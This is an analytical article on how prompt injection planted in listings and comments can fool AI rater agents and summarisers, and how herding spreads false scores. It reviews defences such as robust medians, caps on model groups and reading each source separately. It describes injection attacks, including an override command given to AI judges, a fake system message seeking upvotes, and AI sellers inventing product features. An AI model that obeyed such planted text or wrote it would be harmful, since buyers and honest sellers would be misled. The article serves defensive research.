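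| Network | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents left with no ratings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The groups' behaviour supported the suspicion. Some reused the same scores and labels across long lists of agents, and one reviewer on Base had rated a single agent 1,181 times. But a shared funder does not prove a shared owner, since two strangers may withdraw money from the same exchange.

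The 12 fooled raters in the example would pass all of these checks, because their wallets generally have different funders and each has rated the product only once. The search might flag some of them, for example if one company hosts their agents and funds all the wallets, but such links are unrelated to the injection, so it would flag honest raters just as often.

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, including requiring proof of a real interaction (such as a payment) for each rating, limiting each funder's influence, and making raters put down a stake that they lose after a successful dispute. These changes would make fake reviews much more expensive, which is badly needed when a rating on Base costs a quarter of a cent. They do little against planted text, because the fooled raters can prove a real interaction and would put down the stake in good faith.

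Removing fake ratings could make an injection more effective. Suppose a product has 100 ratings, of which 20 are genuine and 80 come from Sybils that a competitor paid to give it a 2. The 12 fooled raters then have little effect on the mean, which is about 2.4. Removing the Sybils returns the mean to 3.8, and the ratings are now labeled as coming only from verified customers.

### No one has tested the whole chain

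The 3.8, the 0.60 and the climb to 4.16 are calculations, because no published experiment appears to have shown a planted text to many raters, combined their scores and measured the resulting reputation. The arithmetic is certain given the ratings, but it is doubtful that the text would fool every rater running on a given model, including raters that have just had a bad purchase.

Existing experiments cover parts of the chain. One attack in *Who Pays the Price?* is designed to make an agent post a bad rating. A user asks the agent to review a product in line with what recent customers are saying. One of those customer reviews is a planted safety alert, which claims that the product is contaminated and that bots wrote the positive reviews. The attack succeeds if the agent posts a negative review that repeats these false claims. The test covers only one agent and one rating.

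Two market simulations include a working reputation system but no injection. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes, and one dishonest operator runs several sellers under different names. A planted text that worked on every buyer would therefore determine a seller's whole reputation after ten votes.

The other simulation is in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Language models write the product listings, and a seller's reputation falls when customers complain, but a formula generates the complaints, so no rater reads the listings. The study does suggest that false text will be common, since AI sellers told to be honest still made up product features in 63–80% of their listings when under pressure to win sales.

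The nearest thing to a field test comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) found that on 31 January 2026 two accounts, probably run by one person, published 1,884 posts containing a hidden fake system message that asked agents for upvotes and follows. More than a thousand of the posts appeared within one minute. The firm didn't measure whether any agent obeyed.

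There is better evidence that one post can reach many agents. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* reports that security researchers at Zenity Labs put links to their own site in Moltbook posts. Within a week, more than 1,000 different agent installations had visited the site. Posts that told a story worked, while crude injections did not. However, following a link is a much smaller step than giving a false rating.

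Moltbook's operators also changed how agents behave by editing one file, according to an analysis of archived copies of the site in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026). Agents on the network download a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow it. General advice to upvote good posts had almost no effect until the operators made it an explicit step in that checklist. Agents are set up to obey this file, which gives it an advantage over a seller's text. Still, the change shows that a single text can alter how a large population of agents with different owners votes, and that the text's wording and location determine whether it does.

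## How a corrupted rating reaches later raters and summarisers

The calculations so far assume that each rater scores without seeing the others' ratings. But on a public rating system, a buying agent usually looks up a seller's reputation before hiring it. If the result is still in the agent's context after the job, the agent can see the earlier ratings when it scores the seller. In the twenty-rater example, the eight raters that the planted text did not fool could then shift their scores towards the false one.

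### Later raters follow earlier scores

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a score from an earlier round, which was really a random number below 4 unrelated to the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

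How low the earlier score was made little difference, at least in the models the team examined closely, so the models may have reacted mainly to the fact that someone had already rejected the text. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the shift in the one scoring test where the team tried it. On company data with human labels, showing the judge a wrong earlier label made it switch to that label on about 10% of the items it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

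Every earlier score in the main test was a failing one, so the results suggest that a rival's false low rating could lower later ratings but don't show whether a seller's false 5 would raise them as much. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that it would, citing earlier work in which majority opinions raised AI judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, came closer to a real reputation system. A hundred agents rated a film from 1 to 10 one after another, and each saw the average so far. The researchers began each sequence with ten random ratings. The two models, GPT-4o-mini and one from Mistral, were old and small, and they mostly kept to the early average. Without earlier ratings, both rated films positively by default, yet GPT-4o-mini's ratings of one film stayed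 negative to the end after a bad start.

The number of other agents that agree on an answer also affects which answer an agent gives. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer multiple-choice questions after reading the answers and reasons of five others, some of which had been told to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows how often o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, chose the right answer. The questions came from a test of racial and ethnic stereotypes. Some came with a passage that contained the answer. The rest came with a passage that didn't, so the correct answer was "unknown".

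| Misleading agents out of five | Correct when the passage held the answer (%) | Correct when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 71.7 | 27.8 |

One or two misleading agents had almost no effect, but a majority of three had an effect, especially when the passage left the question open. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites a similar finding, that agents go along with the others when their own confidence is low and the others seem very sure. By analogy, a rater that has just received a bad translation should resist false scores better than one that has only read the seller's documents. But in the twenty-rater example, the false scores are already a majority.

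How much a claim sways a model also depends on who makes it. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), agents played an auditor who estimated a figure in a client's accounts and then heard an objection that came with no new evidence. Objections from colleagues and from a reviewer at another firm moved the estimates, but objections from the client's finance chief mostly didn't. A seller is like the client and other buyers are more like the colleagues, so a claim that a rater would discount in a listing may carry more weight when another customer's rating repeats it.

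A small calculation shows what conformity could do to a reputation. Suppose that honest raters start from a 2 and move a fraction c of the way towards the average they see, and that a share f of all raters are fooled and give a 5. After many ratings, the average m settles where

m = 5f + (1 − f)(2 + c(m − 2))

which gives m = 2 + 3f / (1 − (1 − f)c). With 60% of raters fooled and no conformity, the average is 3.8, as before. If honest raters move halfway (c = 0.5), it rises to 4.25, and the honest raters themselves end up giving about 3.1. An aggregation rule that rewards agreement would penalise them less, but only because they had moved towards the false score.

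Conformity also makes the damage last longer. Suppose the seller deletes the text after 20 ratings, when the average is 3.8, and the next 180 raters are all honest. Without conformity, the average falls to 2.18. With c = 0.5 it falls to 2.57, and with c = 1 it never falls, which is roughly what happened with the films. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the value c = 0.5 is invented and the scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured didn't move in proportion to the earlier score.

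### Comments that carry planted text

Ratings can come with written comments and replies, which an agent reads as text, just as it reads the listing. Text planted in a comment can therefore reach every agent that reads the comment.

The attacker can write the comment or trick a rater into writing it. In *Who Pays the Price?*, a planted safety alert makes an agent do this. The attackers in that benchmark could change only what ordinary shoppers and sellers can change, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Their attacks were most likely to succeed when the target was a seller. In a live market, the fooled agent's review would come from a real customer, so the next agent would have little reason to doubt it. Even a rater that recognises planted text could pass it on by quoting it in a warning, though nobody seems to have tested this.

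*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) has the best figures for injection between agents. Paul and Nandy built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents and tried four ways of using one agent's messages to manipulate another. The attacks succeeded 31% of the time on average. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old by now, and the paper reports the highest of the three models' success rates for each attack. The researchers also rewrote texts that had failed in early rounds. Current models would probably do better against the same texts.

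Signing each message cryptographically, so that the receiving agent can check where it came from, cut the 31% to 2.8%. Signing would help much less with ratings, because every ERC-8004 rating already comes from an identifiable wallet. When a rater is fooled, the rating still comes from that rater's own wallet, so the signature proves who submitted the comment but not who determined its content.

*MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) tested an injection on groups of agents that debate a problem until they agree. The injection made one of four agents write messages that looked as if they came from several agents, all supporting the same wrong answer. The attack succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for an older attack, and it still did substantial damage when only one agent in six was compromised. Most of the problems were arithmetic. Agents running on a reasoning model tended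 to trust their own first answer more and resisted the attack better.

Ten invented customers inside one comment don't affect the average that the ERC-8004 contract calculates, because the contract counts submitted ratings. A model that reads the comments has to work out from the text where one customer's comment ends and the next begins. A long comment may also mislead the model without inventing customers. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single misleading agent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 percentage points on questions whose passage contained the answer.

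### One model that summarises all the ratings

Few buyers will read 200 comments, so a platform may have a language model summarise them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) analyses a similar tool that searches a shop and lists each product's good and bad points according to its reviews. An attacker can put instructions in a review to promote one product or discredit others. The harm comes from the false summary, and the tool can't buy anything or change any records, so the common defence of restricting what an agent is allowed to do gives no protection.

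Suppose all 20 raters give the poor product a 2. If planted text makes one of them give a 5 instead, the mean rises to 2.15. If a planted comment corrupts the summarising model instead, the summary can change from a warning to a recommendation while every score stays at 2. This affects everyone who reads the summary, whatever model their own agent runs on.

*ObliInjection* (2025) describes an attack in which researchers added one contaminated passage to a set of Amazon reviews. The resulting summary contained the word they were aiming for 99.0% of the time for "useless", 97.7% for "amazing" and 98.8% for "average". The researchers had optimised the passage, so a comment that a seller writes by hand would probably do worse. They also counted any summary that contained the word as a success, though some of those summaries may have been fairly balanced. Paul and Nandy report a 28% success rate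 for a related attack, in which one compromised agent's output corrupted the result that a coordinating agent put together from all the agents' work.

The most detailed study, Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), used data from a British experiment in which people wrote short opinions on political questions, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and a language model turned each group's opinions into a consensus statement. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group of three to six with planted text and compared the statements that seven models wrote with and without it. The analysis included only cases where the model had reported the majority view correctly before the attack.

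Text in favour of a policy turned 79% of the ambiguous statements, and 58% of the opposing ones, into support. Text against a policy turned 49% of the ambiguous statements, and 35% of the supportive ones, into opposition. Blunt orders, and claims that the group could never agree, worked better than emotional appeals, false experts or invented statistics. Chen and colleagues found the reverse for product recommendations, where invented evidence worked better than commands, but the models in this study were mostly small.

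Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table shows how often the model's statement took the wrong position when one opinion contained an attack.

| Defence | Wrong position (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9 |
| A second model detects planted opinions and deletes them | 47.7 |
| The same, and the model sees each opinion only as a verdict with short reasons | 41.6 |
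| The same, and training teaches the model to count the verdicts before writing | 20.2 |

The detector caught more than 99% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the error rate fell by only about 10 points. Most of the remaining errors presumably came from the model failing to work out what the majority thought, which would explain why training it to count helped most. In a rating system, ordinary software can calculate the average instead, and a platform could flag any summary that contradicts it, though this check would miss an attack that had also corrupted the scores.

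The full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements even when there was no attack. It also depends on a detector recognising the attack, and Gudiño-Rosero expects attackers to study any published detector and write attacks it misses.

Product summaries could be more or less vulnerable than these statements. One comment among 200 may have less influence than one opinion among five. But the models were most vulnerable when opinions were evenly balanced, and a product with twelve 5s and eight 2s is not far from that. Having a model read each comment separately before they are combined would limit a single comment's influence.

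### More visitors, more fooled raters

Marketplaces tend to show highly rated sellers first. If planted text raises a seller's score, more agents will probably visit, read the text and leave false ratings. No published experiment seems to have tested this loop with planted text, so it remains an inference, although parts of it can be calculated or measured.

The extra visitors don't raise the average if the mix of models stays the same, but careful ranking rules favour products with more ratings. Suppose a marketplace uses the Beta score from the last section and ranks sellers by the bottom of the two-standard-deviation range, which was 0.39 for the poor product after 20 ratings. An honest rival with eight positive ratings out of ten gets 0.51 and ranks higher. After 200 ratings the poor product's figure is 0.53, so it overtakes the rival. It is then likely to get more of the new customers,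 which leaves the rival fewer chances to earn ratings.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement of how a ranking affects the later choices that update it. It tested 168,480 agents in populations that each ran on one of 13 models. Each agent saw a list of 48 newly generated songs, picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents saw nothing about the others' choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song had so far, either in random order or with the most popular songs at the top.

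When the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did. This was true for all 13 models, and for 12 of them when the list was in random order. The counts alone were therefore enough to cause herding, and sorting usually made it stronger. Human listeners in a 2006 experiment with a similar design also followed the crowd, but in 15 of 16 runs their later choices moved back towards the songs people liked independently. The AI populations' choices did not consistently move back.

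The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, so the newest models may herd even less. The agents recommended songs instead of scoring them, and a count of recommendations can only go up. In a marketplace that ranks by average score, honest low ratings can pull the average back down, but they can't correct a ranking based on sales or number of ratings.

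## Ways of combining ratings that limit the damage

An aggregation rule can keep raters fooled by planted text from deciding the score, though it can't prevent them from being fooled. The next table applies five rules to the poor product. Honest raters give it a 2 and fooled raters give it a 5, so the ideal result is 2. In the middle column, model A runs eight of the 20 raters instead of 12.

| Rule | Text works on A (12 fooled) | Text works on A, which has 8 raters | Text works on A and B (17 fooled) |
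|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.55 |
| Mean after dropping the four highest and four lowest ratings | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Median | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of the three model groups' averages | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Median of the three model groups' medians | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The plain median gives the right answer when the injected text fools eight raters, but the worst possible answer when it fools 12. Only the median of the group medians is 2 in both cases, but it also fails once the text works on model B too.

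### How many false ratings a rule can take

A rule's *breakdown point* is the share of false ratings it can withstand before someone can move its result to any value. For the median, that share is one half. Nine false 5s among 20 ratings leave the median at 2, ten put it at 3.5, and eleven put it at 5. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because on an unlimited scale a single false rating can move it to any value. On a scale with a maximum, each false rating can move the mean only a limited amount, and the total shift is proportional to the share of false ratings. This is why the mean does better than the median when 12 of the 20 ratings are false.

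A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. With 20 ratings, trimming 20% from each end removes up to four false 5s. If 12 of the ratings are false 5s, trimming raises the score from 3.8 to 4.0, because it discards four of the 12 false ratings and four of the eight honest ones.

In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) applied this theory to panels of AI judges, whose scores are usually averaged. They proved that if any share of the scores comes from badly failing judges, there is no limit to how wrong the average can be, however many judges sit on the panel. They replaced the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single score this is the ordinary median. It becomes useful when each judge scores several qualities at once, since a judge's scores can look normal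 one by one but make no sense together.

In a test of 13 open models with up to half of the scores deliberately corrupted, the geometric median beat the mean by about 19% when the false scores looked plausible for each quality separately. Its advantage was far larger when the false scores were off the scale, but a platform can filter those out anyway. The mean did better under ordinary random error. For errors that follow a bell curve, the median of many ratings is only about as precise as the mean of 64% as many, so a platform that switches to the median loses precision on every product that nobody attacks.

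Staying below the breakdown point doesn't keep the score accurate either. Suppose eight of 20 raters are fooled into giving 5s, and the 12 honest ones give two 1s, five 2s, three 3s and two 4s. The honest median is 2, but the median of all 20 ratings is 3.5, slightly further from 2 than the mean of 3.45. The false ratings can't push the median past the highest honest rating, but they can push it a long way towards that rating.

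The breakdown at one half also explains why Chard's simulated reputations failed so suddenly. In that simulation, honest raters gave a reliable agent 1 and slanderers gave it 0, so its average rating was roughly the share of raters who were honest. Any cut-off near the middle of the scale therefore fails when about half the raters are slanderers.

### Why counting scores can't beat a fooled majority

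A better formula won't fix the results in the first column of the table if it uses only the scores. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, proves this for any rule that treats all raters alike and all answers alike.

A rule for combining ratings that treats all answers alike can't resist both a fooled minority and a fooled majority. Suppose two of five raters are fooled, so that the ratings are three 2s and two 5s. A rule that resists the fooled minority must pick 2 more than half of the time. Because it treats all answers alike, it must also pick 5 more than half of the time when given three 5s and two 2s. But it receives those same ratings when 2 is correct and three raters are fooled, so in that case it is wrong more than half of the time.

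There are two ways around this, and each gives up one of the assumptions. One is to treat high scores with more suspicion than low ones. For example, a platform could report the fifth-lowest of 20 ratings, which is still 2 with 12 or even 15 fooled raters. The drawback is that a rival could drag a good seller down to 1 by fooling only five raters into giving a 1, and every honest seller would be judged by its least satisfied quarter of customers. This might still be a sensible trade in some markets, because a rival has more trouble than the seller getting text in front of the raters. The method doesn't seem to have been tried against planted text.

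The other way out is to stop treating all raters alike, and to use what the platform knows about their base models.

### Capping a model group's weight

The median of group medians takes the median rating within each group of raters that use the same model, then the median of those medians, so each group counts equally. If model A's 12 raters give a rating of 5, model B's five give 2 and model C's three give 2, the result is 2. To raise it, a seller has to corrupt the ratings of two of the three groups, however many raters each group has.

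A cap is less drastic. Suppose no group may hold more than 40% of the total weight. Model A's share drops from 60% to 40%, the other eight raters share the remaining 60%, and the mean falls from 3.8 to 3.2. A weighted median, which finds the score at which half the total weight has accumulated, falls to 2. Any cap below 50% protects the weighted median against one corrupted group. A cap of 20% protects it against two, but the weights can then add up to 100% only if there are at least five groups.

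*MiniRep*, the system for debating agents, limits the combined influence of each *clone group* (agents on the same model) before it picks which agents' answers count. It also doesn't count agreement within a group as independent support. In tests on competition mathematics, 10 agents faced seven kinds of attack, including coordinated wrong answers and agents that behaved well until they had a high reputation. With agents on a mix of models, *MiniRep* beat all seven alternatives, including simple majority voting and the Beta formula, in all 28 attack conditions. Across every mix of models tested on those problems, it averaged 62.0% correct under attack, against 54.4% for the best alternative.

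*MiniRep*'s results can't be credited to the cap alone, because it also has a small model check each answer and a detector look for suspicious behaviour. Its attackers were agents that lied on purpose, not honest agents that a text had fooled. It also assumes that someone supplies a correct list of which agent runs on which model.

### What mixed committees achieved

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) is the most direct test of mixing models to resist injected scores. It covers attacks on five judges across four tasks, such as comparing chatbot answers and reviewing code, with 50 items per task. An attack counted as successful if it changed the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its choice between two answers.

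The attacks used four kinds of text. The simplest was a command telling the judge to ignore its instructions and give a 10. The second put a string of rare words before the command, a technique from the winning entry in a public contest to make AI judges disagree. The third surrounded the command with relevant-looking context. For the fourth, a program generated new attack texts from the ones that had worked best so far. The table gives success rates in percent.

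| Judge | Plain command | Rare words | Misleading context | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Committee of five mixed models | 18.7 | 15.3 | 22.5 | 26.8 |
| Committee of seven mixed models | 12.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 19.3 |

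The committees of judges used a majority vote for choices and the median for scores. Between 10% and 27% of attacks still succeeded against them, a lower rate than for any single judge under the same attack. Attacks transferred between open models 51–63% of the time, from open models to GPT-4 or Claude 22–35% of the time, and from GPT-4 or Claude to open models 39–52% of the time.

The result points in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but there are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The judges are old models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for example, are several generations behind current ones. The paper names five judges but reports a committee of seven, so at least two seats went to repeated or unnamed models. It also required 60% agreement for a decision, which is a simple majority in a committee of five but one vote more than a majority in a committee of seven. Part of the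 larger committee's improvement may therefore come from the stricter threshold. Finally, most of the published single-judge rates are not multiples of 0.5%, as any share of 200 trials must be. They may be averages of resampled data, but their precision is doubtful either way.

The bigger doubt is whether the committees faced attacks as strong as those used on single judges. Suppose the committee of five consisted of the five named judges, and each followed the attack as often as it followed the best attack when judging alone. A majority would then have followed it about 66% of the time if their failures were independent, and at least 31% of the time however their failures overlapped. (On average, 2.9 of the five judges would follow the attack. At most two follow it when the committee resists, and at most five when it doesn't, so the committee can resist at most 69% of the time.) The reported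 26.8% is below both figures. The comparison is rough, since judges who move in opposite directions can leave a median score unchanged, but it suggests that the text used on the committee was weaker against most of its members than the text used on them one at a time.

Maloyan's PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the automated search as running against one target model, with 50 candidate texts over 20 rounds, or 1,000 queries. A seller could run the same search against a committee of seven for 7,000 queries and keep whichever text moved the final score. No published result covers that case, which is the most important one if the committee's membership is known.

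The thesis appeared in October 2026 but repeats the 2025 committee figures, with wider margins of error. It reports that the automated search succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three models, a size the 2025 paper also tested. That is only slightly below the 42.9% for Claude 3 Opus alone. The headline gain of 47 to 55 points compares the larger committees with Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable judge. The gain over the best single judge is 16 to 24 points.

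Maloyan also explains why the usual justification for committees doesn't apply. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. Under the automated search, Gemma 3 4B was right only about 26% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B about 42%, so adding voters like these should make a majority vote less reliable. Maloyan hypothesizes that models of different designs fail on different texts, so a text tuned to one doesn't work on the others, but he leaves open how different the models have to be.

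The thesis reports one deployment, at the satellite communications company Viasat, which uses a committee of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to rank recommendations, with user reviews among the inputs. Attack success on Viasat's internal data fell by 42 points, and responses took at most 15% longer. Viasat picks the models and runs all three on every item. A rating market can't do either, because each customer brings its own agent and rates only what it bought.

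### Objections to counting by model

To count ratings by model, a platform has to know which model each rater runs, and the ERC-8004 rating record has no field for that. The contract does let a buyer choose which raters to average, so a buyer who knew the groups could ask for each group's average separately. But each rater's owner would be the one declaring its model, and could gain by lying. Suppose the injected text works on model A, and the seller adds two wallets of its own that claim to run on obscure models D and E. Three of the five groups now have a rating of 5, so the median is 5. Two fake raters could not decide the score this way under a plain median of 22 ratings with an honest majority.

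The platform can partly fix this by accepting only models from a fixed list, requiring a minimum number of ratings before a group gets a vote, and putting everyone else in a single "unknown" group. Providers could give stronger proof by signing their models' output, as could hardware that attests which model ran, but ERC-8004's registry for that kind of evidence has no working deployment. Honest owners have little reason to lie about their model, but also little reason to declare it, and a large "unknown" group would discard most of the honest ratings along with the fake ones.

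Another complaint is that group voting wastes information when nobody is attacking. If all 20 raters made independent errors of the same size, the average of the three group averages would be only as precise as a plain mean of 14.6 ratings. The loss is greater when group sizes are very uneven. With 190 raters on A, nine on B and one on C, the result would be only as precise as a plain mean of about eight ratings, and the lone rater on C would have a third of the vote.

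But raters on one model don't make independent errors. In the Amazon study of product descriptions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. With those figures, the plain mean of the 20 ratings is worth 2.2 independent raters and the average of group averages is worth 2.3, so equal votes do slightly better even in the lopsided case. Real customers probably share fewer errors than those judges did, so the true loss of precision lies between the two calculations.

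The lone rater on C is still a problem, since it is easy to fool or fake one agent. One compromise is to weight each group by its effective number of raters. At a correlation of 0.53, the groups of 190, nine and one would get 41%, 37% and 22% of the weight. No group would reach half, and the lone rater's weight would fall by a third.

Models also differ in how generously they rate. In Keuper's peer-review test, without injected instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 94% of papers an acceptable score and Llama 3.1 70B gave 14%. With one vote per group, a product's score would depend partly on which models its customers happened to use. A platform with enough history could first subtract each group's usual generosity, then investigate any unusual gap that remains. For example, it could check a product if a group that normally scores half a star above the others suddenly scores it three stars above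 them. This could cause a false alarm if, for instance, a service really does work better for agents on one model.

Most agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so grouping them by provider gives only three groups, and the seller needs to corrupt two. Splitting each family by version gives more groups, but a text that works on one version often works on others in the same family.

There is no good reply to the objection that an injected text may transfer between models. Suppose a text has a probability q of working on each of the three models, independently. In the 20-rater example, the plain median is corrupted whenever model A is, which has probability q. The median of group medians is corrupted when at least two models are, which has probability 3q² − 2q³.

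| Chance of working on each model | Plain median falls | Median of group medians falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% |

Group voting therefore helps a lot against weak texts but does harm against strong ones. If the models' failures overlap, that benefit shrinks too. The seller also doesn't need one text that works on every model, since a listing has room for a different text for each. Counting votes by model raises the number of models a seller has to break from one to two, and that is probably all it can do while three model families dominate.

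And no rule helps the 92% of rated agents on ERC-8004 that have a single rater.

### Honest raters who don't match each other

Some systems pick the most common answer instead of averaging. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, found that this can let a fooled minority decide the result. Sharma studied an assistant that answers questions about company policy from a stored memory, into which an attacker had slipped one false entry. For each question, the system wrote five answers, each based on a new random draw of five of the 11 relevant entries, and returned the most common one.

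Suppose two of the five draws contain the false entry, and both answers state in the same words that the spending limit is $50,000. The other three answers all mean "I don't know", but each is worded differently. If the system matches answers by wording, the false one wins with two votes against one for each of the others, which Sharma calls the *consistent minority effect*. Grouping the answers by meaning first would let "I don't know" win three to two.

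In a run of 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 93.3% with matching by wording and on 13.3% with matching by verdict, using the same answers. The gap is real, but the sample was small and the 13.3% was low by chance. Over 450 trials, matching by verdict let 37.8% of attacks through. Sharma didn't repeat matching by wording at that scale, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Star ratings mostly keep a fooled minority from determining the most common score, since honest raters who dislike a product will often pick the same number of stars. A scale of 0 to 100 makes this harder to prevent. If injected text fools five of 20 raters into giving 100, and the 15 honest raters scatter between 30 and 50, the most common score is very likely 100. Paying raters for exact matches would have the same flaw, because each fooled rater would match four others and most honest ones would match almost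 nobody. This is easy to fix for numbers, because ordinary software can sort scores into a few broad bands before comparing them. Written comments are harder to group. Sharma used a second language model to sort the answers, but an attacker could also target that model through the text it reads.

The random draws are useful on their own, for example to a platform that summarises comments. If one of 20 comments is planted, a summary of five random comments includes it 25% of the time. If the platform writes five such summaries and takes the majority verdict, the planted comment must appear in at least three to change the result, which happens 10.4% of the time. That is an upper limit on the attack's success, since the summariser may ignore the planted text. Sharma's attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with one false entry in a pool of 20. The limit rises to 40% with two planted entries and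 68% with three, so the defence depends on keeping one party from posting many comments. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one, and correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

### Letting a minority correct the majority

All of these rules count finished verdicts. *The Consensus Trap* proposes letting raters correct mistakes before there is a verdict. Five agents write one answer together, each adding at most 100 tokens before passing the unfinished text to the next. An agent that notices a mistake can correct it, and the others continue from the correction. The group writes five answers this way, and a vote over them decides the result.

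The researchers tested this on mathematics, logic and object-tracking puzzles with five models, and gave some agents an extra line that confidently endorsed a particular wrong answer. When these agents were a minority, writing together was about as accurate as an ordinary majority vote (an average difference of 0.1 points). When three or four of the five agents had the extra line, writing together was 25.1 points more accurate. With three misled agents on Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on one set of algebra questions rose from 11.1% to 68.5%. The gains varied a lot between models. On Mistral Small they were often modest, and on one puzzle with four misled agents, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 43.8%.

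It works because an honest agent's correction moves the text further toward the right answer than a misled agent's turn moves it away. On 32 algebra questions, the researchers stopped after every turn and measured how strongly the unfinished text favoured the right answer over the planted one. An honest turn raised that measure by 0.352 on average, and a misled turn lowered it by only 0.047, so two honest turns outweighed three misled ones. Ordinary AI debate, in which agents read each other's complete answers and then revise their own, recovered much less, at 4.0 points.

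Ratings differ from these puzzles in ways that probably reduce the benefit. A wrong step in algebra is easy to point out, and the other agents can check the correction. It is harder to settle whether a seller was slow or a translation clumsy, although a rater could quote the bad sentence. In the experiment, the misleading line stayed in the private instructions of the misled agents. With ratings, the planted text sits in the listing, which every agent reads, and a fooled agent could copy it into the shared answer, where the agents that had resisted it would see it again. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the method, leaving that for later work.

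Customers with different owners also won't write their reviews together, and if they did, their owners would have to trust strangers' text in their agents' context. The method fits better as a second stage that the platform runs. If the model groups disagree sharply about a product, as A does with B and C in the 20-rater example, the platform could give the delivered work to a small mixed panel that writes one assessment together. In the researchers' timing, shared writing took only about 10% longer than five separate answers. But the panel, like the raters, would be reading material that the seller supplied.

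## Limiting what the rated party can write into the evidence

If the text in the poor product's listing works on all three base models, all 20 raters give it a 5, as they would an excellent product, so the platform can't tell the two apart, however it combines the scores. It can still change what the raters read before they score.

### Reading each source separately

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends that a tool for summarising product reviews use a separate model call for each review. Each call receives only that review and can answer only in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software then adds up the answers.

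Limiting the output matters as much as separating the reviews. A model that could return a free paragraph might copy the injected instruction into it and pass it to the next stage, but a number from 1 to 5 cannot contain an instruction. A malicious review can still get favourable ratings in every category, though its author could have achieved that with an ordinary glowing review. The method needs one model call per review and a list of categories chosen beforehand, and a shopper who knows little about toasters may leave out an important one.

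*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a formal guarantee for systems that fetch passages from the web or a database and have a model answer a question from them. The simplest version of the argument uses a vote. Suppose a model reads ten comments about a product one at a time and votes "good" or "poor" after each, and an attacker wrote one of the comments. The nine honest comments produce six votes for "poor" and three for "good". The planted comment can add only one vote to "good", so "poor" wins whatever the comment contains. In general, the verdict is safe if its lead among the honest sources is larger than the number of planted ones.

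With no attack, their system answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, against 69% for a system that read all the passages together. When the attacker planted one passage among ten, as in most of the tests, the researchers could prove that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. The models were old, but no filter can guarantee correct answers regardless of how clever the attack is.

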